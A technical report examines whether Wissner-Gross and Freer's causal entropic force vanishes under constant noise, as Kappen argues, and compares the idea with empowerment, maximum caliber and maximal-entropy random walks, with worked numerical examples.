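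## Is the force zero under the paper's own assumptions?

Hilbert Kappen, a physicist at Radboud University Nijmegen, argues in his *Comment* that if the noise is the same in every state, every state has the same causal path entropy, so the entropy has no slope and the force is zero. He adds that all four systems in the 2013 letter have noise of this kind, and that the theory therefore cannot explain how the simulations behaved. His proof holds for the definition as Wissner-Gross and Freer wrote it. It is still uncertain whether something in their simulations, most plausibly the treatment of the walls, fell outside the proof's assumptions.

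### Why every step adds the same entropy

Kappen considers a system that moves in discrete steps. Each step has a predictable part, which can include gravity, friction or any other force, and a random part, which comes from a bell curve with variance ν. Since the path entropy of a Markov process is a sum of expected one-step entropies, the proof only needs the entropy of a single step. For one coordinate, this is

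s = ½ ln(2πν) + ½

The predictable part shifts the centre of the bell curve but doesn't change its width, and only the width affects the entropy. If ν is the same everywhere, s is too, and a path of T steps has an entropy of T × s from any starting state. With ν = 1, for example, each step adds 1.419 nats, so a ten-step path has an entropy of 14.19 nats whether the system starts in the middle of a box or near a corner. The proof still holds if the noise changes over time, or if some coordinates receive no noise.

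A small push matters far more to an upright pole than to a hanging one, but the two can have the same path entropy. A simple example, which is not Kappen's, shows why. Suppose one system doubles any deviation at each step, roughly as an upright pole does, and another halves it, like a damped hanging pole. Both start with no deviation and receive random pushes with a variance of 1. After two steps, the final position has a variance of 5 in the first system and 1.25 in the second, which gives entropies of 2.224 and 1.531 nats. The path entropy is 2.838 nats in both systems. The first system's paths spread out further, but the extra spread is fully predictable from the first step, so it adds no uncertainty to the path as a whole.

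The same result appears in work on the free energy principle, a theory that describes certain systems as if they were inferring the causes of what they sense. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) derive a path entropy that depends only on the covariance of the noise. The result therefore holds both for their noise, which varies smoothly, and for Kappen's, which jumps independently at each step. Their derivation is exact for linear systems and accurate over short times for others. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), the path entropy depends only on the noise because random fluctuations are the only source of uncertainty about a path once its starting state is known.

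### The same answer from equation 11

Equation 11, which the computer evaluates, also gives zero in the absence of walls. The following check is not in Kappen's comment. The equation averages the first random push, f₀, multiplied by the logarithm of the path's probability. Without walls, that probability depends only on the pushes that produced the path:

ln Pr = constant − (f₀² + f₁² + … )/(2σ²)

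Here σ² is the variance of one push. Pushes to the left and right are equally likely, so f₀ averages to zero, and so does f₀³. The later pushes are independent of the first, so the average of f₀f₁² is the average of f₀ times the average of f₁², which is also zero. Every term therefore vanishes, whatever the internal forces are. A program that samples a limited number of paths would still calculate a nonzero force in a random direction at each moment.

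The force therefore vanishes when the noise is constant, as well as in the three limits that Wissner-Gross and Freer list. Constant noise covers many more systems than those limits do.

For the cart and pole, the noise in the cart's speed does depend on the state, because the pole's angle affects how far a given push moves the cart. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) uses an equation that divides the random force on the cart by M + m sin²θ, where M is the cart's mass, m is the pole's mass and θ is the pole's angle from the vertical. With a one-kilogram cart and a 100-gram pole, the entropy of the cart's next speed is ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095 nats lower when the pole is horizontal than when it is vertical.

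This gives the entropy a slope, but the slope doesn't favour balancing. Upright and hanging poles start with the same one-step entropy. The upright pole then falls through the horizontal, while under mild noise the hanging pole stays near the vertical, so the hanging pole has the higher path entropy. The letter's derivation gives each forced coordinate a fixed effective mass, so this complication doesn't arise and Kappen's result applies directly.

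### Continuous time and the choice of units

Making the steps shorter doesn't solve the problem, because the path entropy has no continuous-time limit. In Kappen's continuous-time version, the noise over a short step dt has variance ν dt, so the entropy of each step falls without bound as dt shrinks, while the number of steps grows. If ν is 1 per second, one second of motion has a path entropy of 2.7 nats at ten steps per second, −88 nats at a hundred and −2,035 nats at a thousand.

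Entropy can be negative here because a continuous quantity has a probability density, which can be greater than 1. A density also depends on units, so measuring a particle's position in centimetres instead of metres raises the entropy of each step by ln 100 = 4.605 nats, although the particle moves as before. If the probabilities of all paths add up to 1, this change is the same for every starting state, so it doesn't affect the force.

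The usual remedy is to measure a distribution against a reference. Friston and colleagues do this with a constant reference density, following the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Kappen suggests comparing the system with a second process that has the same noise but a different drift, meaning a different predictable part of the motion. For one coordinate, the relative entropy is

K = ½ ⟨∫ u²/ν dt⟩

where u is the difference between the two drifts and the angle brackets denote an average over the system's paths. The same quantity appears as the cost of control in Kappen's work on path-integral control. K remains finite in continuous time and can vary from state to state, so Kappen allows that its gradient may produce the reported force. But K depends on the reference process, which the letter does not specify.

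Some simple cases, again not Kappen's, show that the choice of reference can largely determine where a particle goes. Suppose the particle diffuses freely and the force pushes it towards lower K, where its motion is closer to the reference. If the reference is also free diffusion, K is zero everywhere and there is no force. If the reference includes a spring that pulls the particle towards the centre of the box, the force points to the centre. If the spring pulls towards a corner, the force points to that corner.

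### What happens at a wall

The force is most likely to be non-zero at the walls, where the result depends on how a program handles paths that would leave the allowed region.

An absorbing wall removes every path that touches it. Kappen points out that the remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so path entropy can depend on the starting state even if the noise doesn't. Any resulting behaviour would come entirely from the system's interaction with the walls.

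With absorbing walls, the direction of the force can also depend on the choice of units, a problem Kappen doesn't mention. Suppose the particle's next position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Far from the wall, the one-step entropy is 3.72 nats when measured in centimetres and −0.88 nats in metres. At the wall, half of the possible steps disappear, which halves these figures to 1.86 and −0.44. Since the force points towards higher entropy, it pushes the particle away from the wall if lengths are in centimetres and towards the wall if they are in metres. An absorbing wall also invalidates equation 6, which drops a term that is zero only if the path probabilities add up to 1.

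Kappen, however, says the letter states that all collisions are elastic. He argues that a path that bounces off a wall is the mirror image of the one that would have continued through it, so bouncing doesn't change the entropy. This is right if a path includes both position and momentum, but not if it includes only position.

The wall in effect folds the bell curve, so that the part beyond the wall lands on top of the part inside. When the curve's centre is at the wall, the two halves coincide, so the possible positions occupy half as much space and the entropy falls by ln 2 = 0.693 nats. A particle could have reached any given position directly or by bouncing, and only its momentum distinguishes the two cases. When the entropy includes momentum, they stay distinct and no entropy is lost. The only exception is a curve centred exactly on the wall, and an exception at a single point cannot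 create a slope in the entropy around it.

If the program discards any step that crosses the wall and draws another, it cuts off part of the bell curve and scales up the rest. Fewer steps are then possible near the wall, so the entropy is lower there even if the program records momentum.

The table gives the entropy lost in one step near a single flat wall. Distance is measured from the wall to the centre of the bell curve, in standard deviations. Neither Kappen nor the 2013 letter gives these figures.

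| Distance from wall | Bounce, position only | Bounce, position and momentum | Discard and redraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.078 |

Kappen's objection does not apply to the five-cell corridor because the walls remove moves. A walker has two choices in an end cell and three elsewhere, so the noise is not the same in every state. In a variant, the walker always chooses among three moves and stays put if it walks into a wall. If the record contains only its position, a walker in an end cell stays there with a probability of 2/3, and the one-step entropy there is 0.637 nats. If the record also includes collisions with the wall, the three outcomes are distinct, so the entropy is ln 3 = 1.099 nats in every cell and the force is zero throughout the corridor.

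In the letter, a path includes positions and momenta, so with ideal elastic bounces the causal entropic force on the particle in the box should be zero. But equation 10 treats the probability of the first period as a bell curve in position alone. A program that handled later periods the same way could fail to distinguish a bounce from a direct path, and so push the particle away from the walls. The simulated bounces may not have been ideal either. Each random push lasts for a whole period, so it keeps pressing the particle towards the wall after a bounce, and the path is not an exact mirror image. This could make the entropy vary very close to the wall, by an amount that depends on the length of the period, ε.

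Walls are a less convincing explanation for why the pole stays upright, because it can swing in a full circle. If the cart's track has ends, they limit where the cart can go but don't directly favour an upright pole.

### Hidden coordinates and final positions

Kappen allows that the force could also be nonzero if a path leaves out some of the system's coordinates. The remaining coordinates may then not be Markov, in which case the sum over steps doesn't apply. He grants that this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle or the pole. That may be too narrow, since leaving out momentum can also produce a force on a particle near a wall.

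However, hidden coordinates are inconsistent with the letter, because equation 11 includes the movements of the whole system. Wissner-Gross and Freer average only over the heat bath's behaviour. The bath's pushes are independent from one period to the next, so the remaining system is still Markov.

It is also possible that the 2013 program measured something other than path entropy. Kappen's proof doesn't cover the entropy of final positions, which walls can change even if the noise is constant. This may be why the program in *Notes On Entropic Forcing*, which compares end points, moves its particle to the centre. An older README for dyth's reimplementation, reproduced by the software-update service Dependabot, credits pseudocode and equations in the letter's supplementary material. The method it describes also uses the likelihood of each walk's destination. If dyth followed that pseudocode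 closely, the original program may have done the same. This is weak evidence, though, because dyth says the code cannot reliably reproduce the experiment.

### A competing claim to the formulas

Enrique Canessa, of the Abdus Salam International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, raises a different complaint in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*. He says that he had published the letter's main relations a decade earlier, and sets four of its formulas beside his own. The closest match is with equation 6. In Canessa's version, the force is

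F = −k_B T Σ (∂p_i/∂x) ln p_i

where p_i is the probability that the system is in state i, and x is a displacement.

The similarity between the formulas is weak evidence of priority, because anyone who differentiates Shannon entropy with respect to position gets an expression of this form, provided the probabilities add up to 1. Canessa's probabilities describe the states a system can be in, while those of Wissner-Gross and Freer describe whole paths from a given starting state. His formulas contain no time horizon, so they don't express the idea of moving towards a more varied future. His probabilities also change with position because the energies of the states change, whereas the derivative in equation 10 comes from the random push over one short period.

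Canessa can reasonably claim to have linked force and entropy earlier, but the formulas he lists don't include the causal part of the proposal. His complaint also doesn't affect Kappen's proof, because whether a formula gives zero when applied to paths doesn't depend on how old it is.

### Replies and repairs

Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply to either comment. Later researchers have continued to use the original definition. For example, *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) presents the force as a push towards states with larger causal path entropy.

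Some later work avoids the zero-force result by using discrete models. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* represents the future as a branching tree with equally likely paths. The entropy is then the logarithm of the number of paths, which can vary with the starting point. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) uses causal entropy in a toy model of a poverty trap to measure how many different pathways remain open. It uses the measure only descriptively and doesn't claim that anything pushes people towards higher values. It also notes that the model must specify the actions available to people, such as moving away from a dangerous threshold. Path entropy is useful in these models, but they don't explain how a continuous system with constant noise could produce the 2013 results.

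Tiomkin and colleagues come closest to a repair with a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing. The agent chooses only a first action, the kick, and the method calculates the most information that this action can carry into the path that follows. The method discards variety that the agent can't control, so it is closely related to empowerment, although empowerment usually concerns a sequence of actions and a single later state.

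The kicked version can vary between states even if the noise is constant, because the effect of a small kick depends on where the system is. In the simplest case, the information is ½ ln(1 + R), where R is the variance that the kick causes in the outcome divided by the variance from noise. This gives 0.35 nats if the two variances are equal, and 1.15 nats if the system amplifies the kick until its variance is nine times that of the noise. R is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on the choice of units. An upright pole amplifies small kicks, which gives a controller a reason to move towards that position.

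Tiomkin and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum, with a horizon of half a second and a motor too weak to lift it directly. The controller swung the pendulum back and forth until it reached the top after about ten seconds, then held it there with very small torques. As they shortened the time step, the result converged, but they report this check only for ordinary empowerment. Their calculation assumes weak controls and small noise.

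The kicked version gives the intuition about the upright pole a sound mathematical form, but it changes the quantity that the controller maximises. As Tiomkin and colleagues explain, it favours states that are sensitive to the agent's actions rather than those with the highest path entropy.

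## How does causal path entropy differ from empowerment?

Causal path entropy measures how varied a system's future is, while empowerment measures how much of that variety an agent can choose.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted to measure how good a situation is without programmers having to redesign the measure for every task. Money gives a person more choices, high status gives a chimpanzee more possible mates, and a good position in the board game Othello gives a player more legal moves. Klyubin and colleagues summed up the common principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

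### Definition and calculation

Suppose an agent takes a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, starting at time t, and its sensors then show S_{t+n}. The n-step empowerment of its present state is

max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n})

where p(aⁿ) gives the probability of each whole sequence. This is the channel capacity from the agent's actions to what it later observes. If its sensors show everything, the observation is simply the later state. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has an empowerment of zero. One that can reliably bring about either of two observations has an empowerment of ln 2 = 0.693 nats.

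In this definition, the agent chooses the whole sequence of actions in advance and doesn't react to what it sees along the way. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) call this open-loop empowerment and note that a version with feedback is possible but harder to compute.

If actions have uncertain results, programs usually find the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, set out step by step. The program first gives every action sequence the same probability. For each sequence a, it then calculates how far the results of that sequence differ from the average results of all sequences:

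d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) ln [p(s′|a) / p(s′)]

It multiplies the probability of each sequence by e^d(a), rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats until the values settle. The average of d(a) is the current estimate of empowerment.

In the earlier example, four buttons control three lamps, and two of the buttons share a lamp. At first, each button has probability 1/4. The shared lamp lights half the time, so d is ln 2 for its two buttons and ln 4 for the others, and the average is 1.040 nats. After one update, the two shared buttons have probability 1/6 each and the other two have 1/3 each. Every lamp now lights a third of the time, so d is ln 3 for every button, and the algorithm has found the capacity of 1.099 nats. Most problems take more rounds. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) gives the convergence rate as O(1/N), which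 means the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as 1/N over N rounds.

Empowerment gives each state a score, but an agent still needs a rule for choosing actions. The usual rule is greedy. The agent estimates the expected empowerment of the next state for each available action, takes the action with the highest value, and repeats. It uses the probabilities that Blahut–Arimoto finds only to score states, not to choose actions. An agent can therefore reach a highly empowered state and stay there without using any of its options.

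### The corridor with a walker in control

Suppose the walker in the five-cell corridor chooses each move instead of moving at random, and every move succeeds. Its two-step empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach in two steps.

| Two steps or ticks | End cell | Next cell | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells within reach | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Empowerment of the walker in control | 1.099 | 1.386 | 1.609 |
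| Causal path entropy of the random walker | 1.589 | 2.062 | 2.197 |

With a short horizon, both measures rise from the ends of the corridor to the middle. With a horizon of one step, the two measures equal each other in every cell, because each move leads to a different cell. With three steps, the walker can reach the whole corridor from the middle cell or either of its neighbours, so these three cells all have an empowerment of ln 5. With four steps, it can reach every cell from anywhere, so empowerment is the same throughout the corridor and a greedy agent has no reason to move. Causal path entropy is still highest in the middle at this and every longer horizon.

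### Control and noise

The 2013 formulation has no actions, so a direct comparison has to treat the agent's action as one of the random influences on the system. For an action A and the next state S′, the joint entropy then has three parts:

H(A,S′) = I(A;S′) + H(A|S′) + H(S′|A)

I(A;S′) is the variety that the action A carries into the next state S′. H(A|S′) is variety in the action that doesn't show up in the next state, and H(S′|A) is variety in the next state that the action doesn't control. The one-step counterpart of causal path entropy is the entropy of the next state alone, H(S′) = I(A;S′) + H(S′|A). It therefore includes noise, which empowerment leaves out.

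The following table applies this to four simple cases, with all available actions equally likely. No other action probabilities would give higher mutual information in any of these cases, so the mutual information equals the empowerment.

| Case | State entropy | Empowerment | Action variety without effect | Uncontrolled variety | Joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions lead to four different states | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
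| Four actions all give the same random draw among four states | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 2.773 |
| Four actions all lead to one state | 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| A single action changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

State entropy does not distinguish outcomes the agent controls from outcomes that occur at random, so it can rank two situations in the opposite order from empowerment. Suppose one room has a switch with two reliable settings, and another has a machine that picks one of eight outcomes at random whatever the agent does. The room with the switch has a state entropy and an empowerment of 0.693 nats. The room with the machine has a state entropy of 2.079 nats and an empowerment of zero. A force based on state entropy would push the agent towards the machine, while an agent that maximised empowerment would go to the switch.

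Tiomkin and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe empowerment as the entropy of the part of a process that an agent can actively generate, as opposed to the entropy of passive diffusion. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* describes mutual information as a measure of both how controllable and how varied outcomes are. In the lottery, the outcomes vary but the agent can't control them. When all actions lead to one state, outcomes are neither varied nor controllable, although an agent that also valued the entropy of its own actions would still count 1.386 nats there.

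Some psychological research supports separating control from noise. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, cite the psychologist Martin Seligman's argument, from his work on learned helplessness, that people learn to avoid situations where their actions seem to have random effects or none. They also cite experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration during a control task and performed better when their empowerment was high. These findings suggest that people care about control, but don't show that they calculate a channel capacity.

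When an agent doesn't know where it is, its empowerment falls, but a path entropy estimated from its own beliefs would rise because the future looks more varied. For example, an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions has an empowerment of ln 4 ≈ 1.386 nats if it knows its position. If it has no idea of its position, it can't predict what its position sensor will show after any move, so its empowerment is zero.

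This matters for agents that learn a model of their world, because a region they have barely explored can look noisy. Salge and colleagues warned in 2014 that an empowerment-driven agent might avoid such a region even if it would offer much control once understood. An agent that maximised path entropy could make the opposite mistake and go there because its predictions were poor.

The two measures differ most in a deterministic world, where causal path entropy is zero everywhere. Empowerment can still be positive there, because it depends on what the agent could do. Each action sequence has only one possible result, so H(S′|A) is zero, and the mutual information is greatest when all reachable results are equally likely. Empowerment is this maximum, which equals the logarithm of the number of reachable observations.

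In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment in a ten-by-ten maze. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 3.12 to 4.44 nats, and from the best cell an agent could reach 85 of the 100 cells in ten moves. Cells with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. The causal path entropy of every cell is zero, unless something moves the agent at random. A pollen grain in water, by contrast, has high causal path entropy because its future is highly varied, but it has no empowerment because it has no actions.

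### Final states and whole paths

Ordinary empowerment depends only on where a sequence of actions ends, while causal path entropy also depends on the route. From the middle of the corridor, nine two-step paths lead to five cells. Going left and then right, going right and then left, and staying put twice all end in the middle.

Because of this overlap, empowerment grows much more slowly with the horizon than path entropy does. On an endless grid where an agent can move in four directions or stay put, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its empowerment is 4.11 nats for five steps and 5.40 for ten. If the agent instead picks among the five moves at random with equal probability, each step adds ln 5 to the path entropy, which is 8.05 nats for five steps and 16.09 for ten. Neither measure varies from place to place on this grid, so neither favors any direction.

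Path entropy adds up step by step in a Markov process, but empowerment doesn't. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, point out that a state's empowerment can't be calculated from that of its neighbours, so a program has to solve a separate optimisation problem for each state.

Empowerment can be defined over whole paths. Tiomkin and colleagues give a general formula in which a programmer chooses how many steps the agent acts for, how long it then waits, and which later states count. In ordinary empowerment, the agent acts throughout and only the last state counts, while in the kicked version it acts once and the whole path that follows counts.

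Researchers have also added feedback, so that later actions can depend on what the agent has seen. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits this version to Capdepuy, who replaced mutual information with directed information. At each step, directed information measures how much the actions so far reveal about the new state beyond what earlier states reveal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) allows feedback and considers the whole path, not only the final state. It explains that the result is never smaller than ordinary empowerment, because an agent with feedback can still follow a fixed sequence of actions and the path includes the final state.

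Feedback can greatly increase empowerment. Suppose a random signal determines which of two buttons lights which of two lamps. If the agent must choose a button before seeing the signal, its empowerment over the lamps is zero, because nobody could tell from its choice which lamp lit up. If it sees the signal first, it can choose the lamp, and its empowerment is 0.693 nats. Salge and colleagues nevertheless expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would require much more computation.

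Counting whole paths brings empowerment much closer to path entropy. In the corridor, a walker in control has five possible two-step paths from an end cell, eight from the next cell and nine from the middle. The logarithms of these counts give empowerments of 1.609, 2.079 and 2.197 nats, while the random walker's path entropies are 1.589, 2.062 and 2.197 nats. The small gaps arise because the random walker doesn't take all its paths equally often. When the result of every action is certain, whole-path empowerment is the highest path entropy that any choice of actions can produce. So the remaining difference between the measures comes from noise that the agent doesn't control.

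### Does empowerment avoid the zero-force problem?

Like the kicked version, ordinary empowerment can vary between states even if the noise is constant, so Kappen's proof doesn't apply to it. Tiomkin and colleagues calculate both with a sum that extends the formula ½ ln(1 + R) to several directions:

½ Σ ln(1 + ρ_i σ_i)

where ρ_i is the system's sensitivity to the controls in one independent direction, and σ_i is the share of the control power that goes into that direction. The program divides the available power so that the sum is as large as possible. With sensitivities of 4 and 1 and a total power of 1, the best division is 0.875 and 0.125, which gives 0.811 nats. An equal division gives 0.752.

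Ordinary empowerment swung the same simulated pendulum upright in about 13 seconds, compared with about ten for the kicked version. The two versions differ in how long the agent acts and in which states count, so the times don't isolate the effect of counting whole paths. Ordinary empowerment also balanced a double pendulum with both links upright, using a motor only at the joint between them.

However, these results depend on an assumption about noise. In the pendulum model, random torque enters the system in the same place as the motor's torque, so an unstable position amplifies both equally. Tiomkin and colleagues therefore add a fixed amount of noise to the observation of the final state, which they call essential for comparing empowerment between states. Without this added noise, the signal-to-noise ratio in their linear approximation would be the same everywhere, and so would empowerment.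 The kicked version would also be the same everywhere, because the first state after the kick would already contain all the information about the kick that the later path could provide.

With observation noise, the upright position scores highly because it magnifies the motor's small pushes until they stand out from the noise. Assuming such noise is reasonable for an agent with imperfect sensors, but it means the preference for balancing comes from both the sensor noise and the pendulum's mechanics.

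### Counting options, and what it costs

The simplest way to measure open options is to count them. Othello players count legal moves, and we can similarly count the states an agent could reach within n steps. In a deterministic world where the agent observes everything, the logarithm of the number of reachable states equals its empowerment. Noise makes the count misleading, because an agent whose next state is picked at random can reach as many states as one that fully controls its next state.

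Counting reachable states also leaves out how likely an agent is to reach each one by chance. Suppose 91% of all action sequences lead to one state, and 1% lead to each of nine others. An agent that knows its world can choose any of the ten, so its empowerment is ln 10 = 2.303 nats. If it picks sequences at random, the entropy of its final state is 0.500 nats. An option that requires one exact sequence of moves, such as opening a combination lock, therefore counts fully toward empowerment but adds almost nothing to causal path entropy.

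Rare options also make counting by random sampling unreliable. Salge and colleagues used this method in 2014 for an agent in a three-dimensional world of blocks, because checking every sequence took too long. With the ten states above, 100 random sequences would reach about seven on average. If the states were equally likely, 50 sequences would almost always reach all ten.

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 9.8 million of ten. In a small deterministic world, a program can avoid listing them by extending the set of reachable states one step at a time. With noise, it generally needs the distribution of results for each sequence and then has to run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

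Mylonas and Moreno-Bote encountered this problem in a world of only 25 cells, because their agent's state also included its energy and its beliefs about two food sources. They ran about 50 rounds of Blahut–Arimoto for each state and limited the horizon to five steps because ten would have taken too much computation. The food sources were eight moves apart, so an agent at one couldn't take the other into account. Path entropy avoids this problem in small worlds because it is a sum over steps.

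### Which came first, and does one contain the other?

In the 2013 LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a commenter from a research group that collaborated with Daniel Polani complained that Wissner-Gross and Freer had missed years of earlier work. The commenter called Polani's empowerment "essentially identical" to their concept, and thought it understandable, but not entirely acceptable, that newcomers to the field might not have known about it.

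The complaint about priority is well founded. Klyubin and colleagues published the general idea eight years before the 2013 letter, and in 2008 they used a pole on a cart as a test case. Their 2005 experiment with a box also anticipated part of the tool puzzle. On an open grid, an agent that could make five moves had an empowerment of 4.11 nats. Near a box it could push, this rose to as much as 5.40, because the agent could also choose where the box ended up. If its sensors didn't detect the box, its empowerment stayed at 4.11. Similarly, disc III in the tool puzzle adds variety only because the calculation includes its movements.

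The idea of keeping options open is older than either research programme. Salge and colleagues quote the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's rule that one should always act to increase the total number of choices. Klyubin and colleagues added a precise measure of the choices an agent can control and observe.

However, the lottery and the deterministic maze show that the claim that the two concepts are essentially identical is wrong. Polani and his co-authors were more careful in 2014, when they called the causal entropic proposal "a very similar action principle" motivated by thermodynamics, whereas theirs was motivated by evolution and psychology.

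In 2013, they had gone further and described it as a simpler "proto-empowerment" that might arise in physical systems before life. They said this depended on someone deriving the principle of maximum entropy production from more basic physics, and considered the attempts so far unsuccessful. The derivation matters for whether such a force exists in nature, but a programmer can calculate causal path entropy without it.

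Causal entropic forcing, as defined in 2013, is not a special case of empowerment. Tiomkin and colleagues say that their general formula covers earlier accounts of intrinsic motivation, but it includes only the kicked version of causal entropic forcing. No choice of horizon or waiting time in the formula recovers the 2013 definition, because mutual information always leaves out variety that the agent can't control.

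## How is it related to maximum caliber and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning?

Causal entropic forces, maximum caliber and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning all use the entropy of paths, but they differ in what they vary to increase it. A causal entropic force takes the path probabilities as given and pushes the system towards states where their entropy is higher. Maximum caliber adjusts the path probabilities themselves to predict what a system will do, while maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to decide what an agent should do. Empowerment replaces path entropy with a different quantity.

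| Method | What stays fixed | What varies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum caliber | Known averages and a reference distribution | The probabilities of the paths | A prediction |
| Causal entropic force | The passive dynamics | The state from which the paths start | A push on the system |
| Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning | The reward and the world's responses to actions | The policy | A rule for choosing actions |

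### Inferring paths from averages

In 1957 Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only a few averages about a system should use the probability distribution with the highest entropy that fits those averages. Maximum caliber applies the same rule to paths. *Maximum Caliber* (Dixit, Wagoner and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with road traffic. An analyst who knows only a few average rates, such as how many cars travel from Chicago to New York in a year, can use it to estimate the traffic on each road.

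The method maximises −Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the probability of a path and q is a reference probability assigned before the analyst learns the averages. If the analyst knows the average of some quantity F, the answer is

p = q e^(−μF) / Z

where μ is a number that makes the average come out right and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that at each tick a walker on an endless row of cells steps left, steps right or stays put, and an observer knows only that it stays put half the time. If q is the same for every path, the formula gives a probability of 1/2 for staying and 1/4 for a step in each direction, independently at every tick. A walker that never stepped left would fit the observation equally well, but the observer has no evidence of such a bias.

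Pachter, Yang and Dill (2023), in *The foundations of statistical physics*, describe entropy maximisation as a method of inference, not a law of physics. The analyst supplies the possible states, the reference distribution and the constraints, and needs a better model if the prediction fails. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013), in *Principles of maximum entropy and maximum caliber in statistical physics*, trace the modern justification for the method to Shore and Johnson, who argued in 1980 that inferences from data are self-consistent only if they maximise entropy.

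Maximum caliber has made some successful predictions. Dixit and colleagues report that it predicts a bell curve for the number of particles that diffuse across a gradient in a given time, which matches experiments. They also report that Fick's law, which makes the average flow proportional to the gradient, still holds when the gradient consists of only a few molecules. These results don't require the particles to seek high path entropy, just as the traffic estimate doesn't require drivers to.

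### Description and prescription

Wissner-Gross and Freer distinguish causal path entropy from Dewar's path information entropy, which allows macrostates that are averages over a whole path, such as the mean flow of heat. They say the gradient of such an entropy can generally only describe a system's large-scale behaviour, whereas the gradient of causal path entropy, taken with respect to the present state, can prescribe how the system's parts move.

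They cite a later paper for this limitation, Dewar's *Maximum Entropy Production as an Inference Algorithm* (2009), which tentatively suggests that maximum entropy production isn't a physical principle. Dewar equates it with Jaynes's method, which "passively translates physical assumptions into macroscopic predictions". Wissner-Gross and Freer's restriction to the present state gives the gradient something to act on, but it doesn't explain why a system would follow the gradient.

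Maximum caliber doesn't explain the push towards higher path entropy either. If an analyst uses the passive dynamics as the reference distribution and has no other information, the formula returns the passive dynamics unchanged, so a particle in a box would just diffuse. The push is therefore an extra assumption.

High path entropy also differs from high entropy production, despite the wording of the 2013 letter's introduction. In *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, Bruers (2007) found that one of Dewar's derivations leads to minimum entropy production when a system is close enough to equilibrium that flows are proportional to the forces driving them. Dixit and colleagues derive the same minimum principle from maximum caliber, also near equilibrium.

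### A random walk that makes long paths equally likely

A walker that chooses each move with equal probability doesn't generally take all paths equally often, because some paths pass through places with fewer choices. *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2008) defines a walk in which all paths of the same length between the same two points are equally likely.

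To construct it, let A_ij be 1 if the walker can go from place i to place j in one step, and 0 otherwise. The next step is to find the largest number λ, and a positive value ψ_i for each place, that satisfy

Σ_j A_ij ψ_j = λψ_i

The walker then moves from i to j with probability A_ij ψ_j/(λψ_i). Multiplying these probabilities along a path cancels the values of ψ for all the intermediate places. In the long run, the share of time the walker spends in place i is proportional to ψ_i².

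The value ψ_i shows how many long paths start from place i compared with other places. *Phase space maximal entropy random walk* (2024) derives the move probabilities by giving every path from a place the same probability, finding the probability of each first step, and letting the path length grow without limit. For a walker next to the end cell of the five-cell corridor, the share of paths that begin with a step towards the end is 1/3 for one tick, 2/8 for two ticks and 5/22 for three, and it approaches 21.1% as the paths get longer.

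The corridor figures were calculated for this report from Burda and colleagues' formulas and do not appear in their papers. Staying put counts as a move, so λ is 1 + √3 ≈ 2.732, and the values of ψ are in the proportions 1, √3, 2, √3 and 1.

| Share of time in each cell | End | Next | Middle | Next | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walk | 15.4% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Maximal-entropy walk | 8.3% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 8.3% |

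From the cell next to the end, the maximal-entropy walker steps to the middle 42.3% of the time, stays put 36.6% of the time and steps to the end 21.1% of the time. The ordinary walker makes each move with probability one third. Maximising path entropy thus produces a drift towards the middle without any added force. However, the maximal-entropy walker's move probabilities have to be calculated from the layout of the whole corridor.

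Burda, Duda and colleagues (2010), in *The various facets of random walk entropy*, say that the ordinary walk maximises entropy locally and the maximal-entropy walk maximises it globally. The ordinary walker makes each choice as random as possible, but it goes to the ends, where it has fewer choices, more often than the maximal-entropy walker does. Its long-run entropy is therefore 0.974 nats per tick, compared with ln 2.732 = 1.005 for the maximal-entropy walker. Burda and colleagues trace the construction back to Shannon and to later work by Parry.

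The difference can be much larger than in the corridor. In 2008, Burda and colleagues removed a small fraction of the links from a square grid whose opposite edges were joined. An ordinary walker spends three quarters as much time at a place with a missing link as at an intact one. If the grid is large enough, the maximal-entropy walker ends up spending almost all its time in the largest roughly circular region without missing links, however small the fraction removed.

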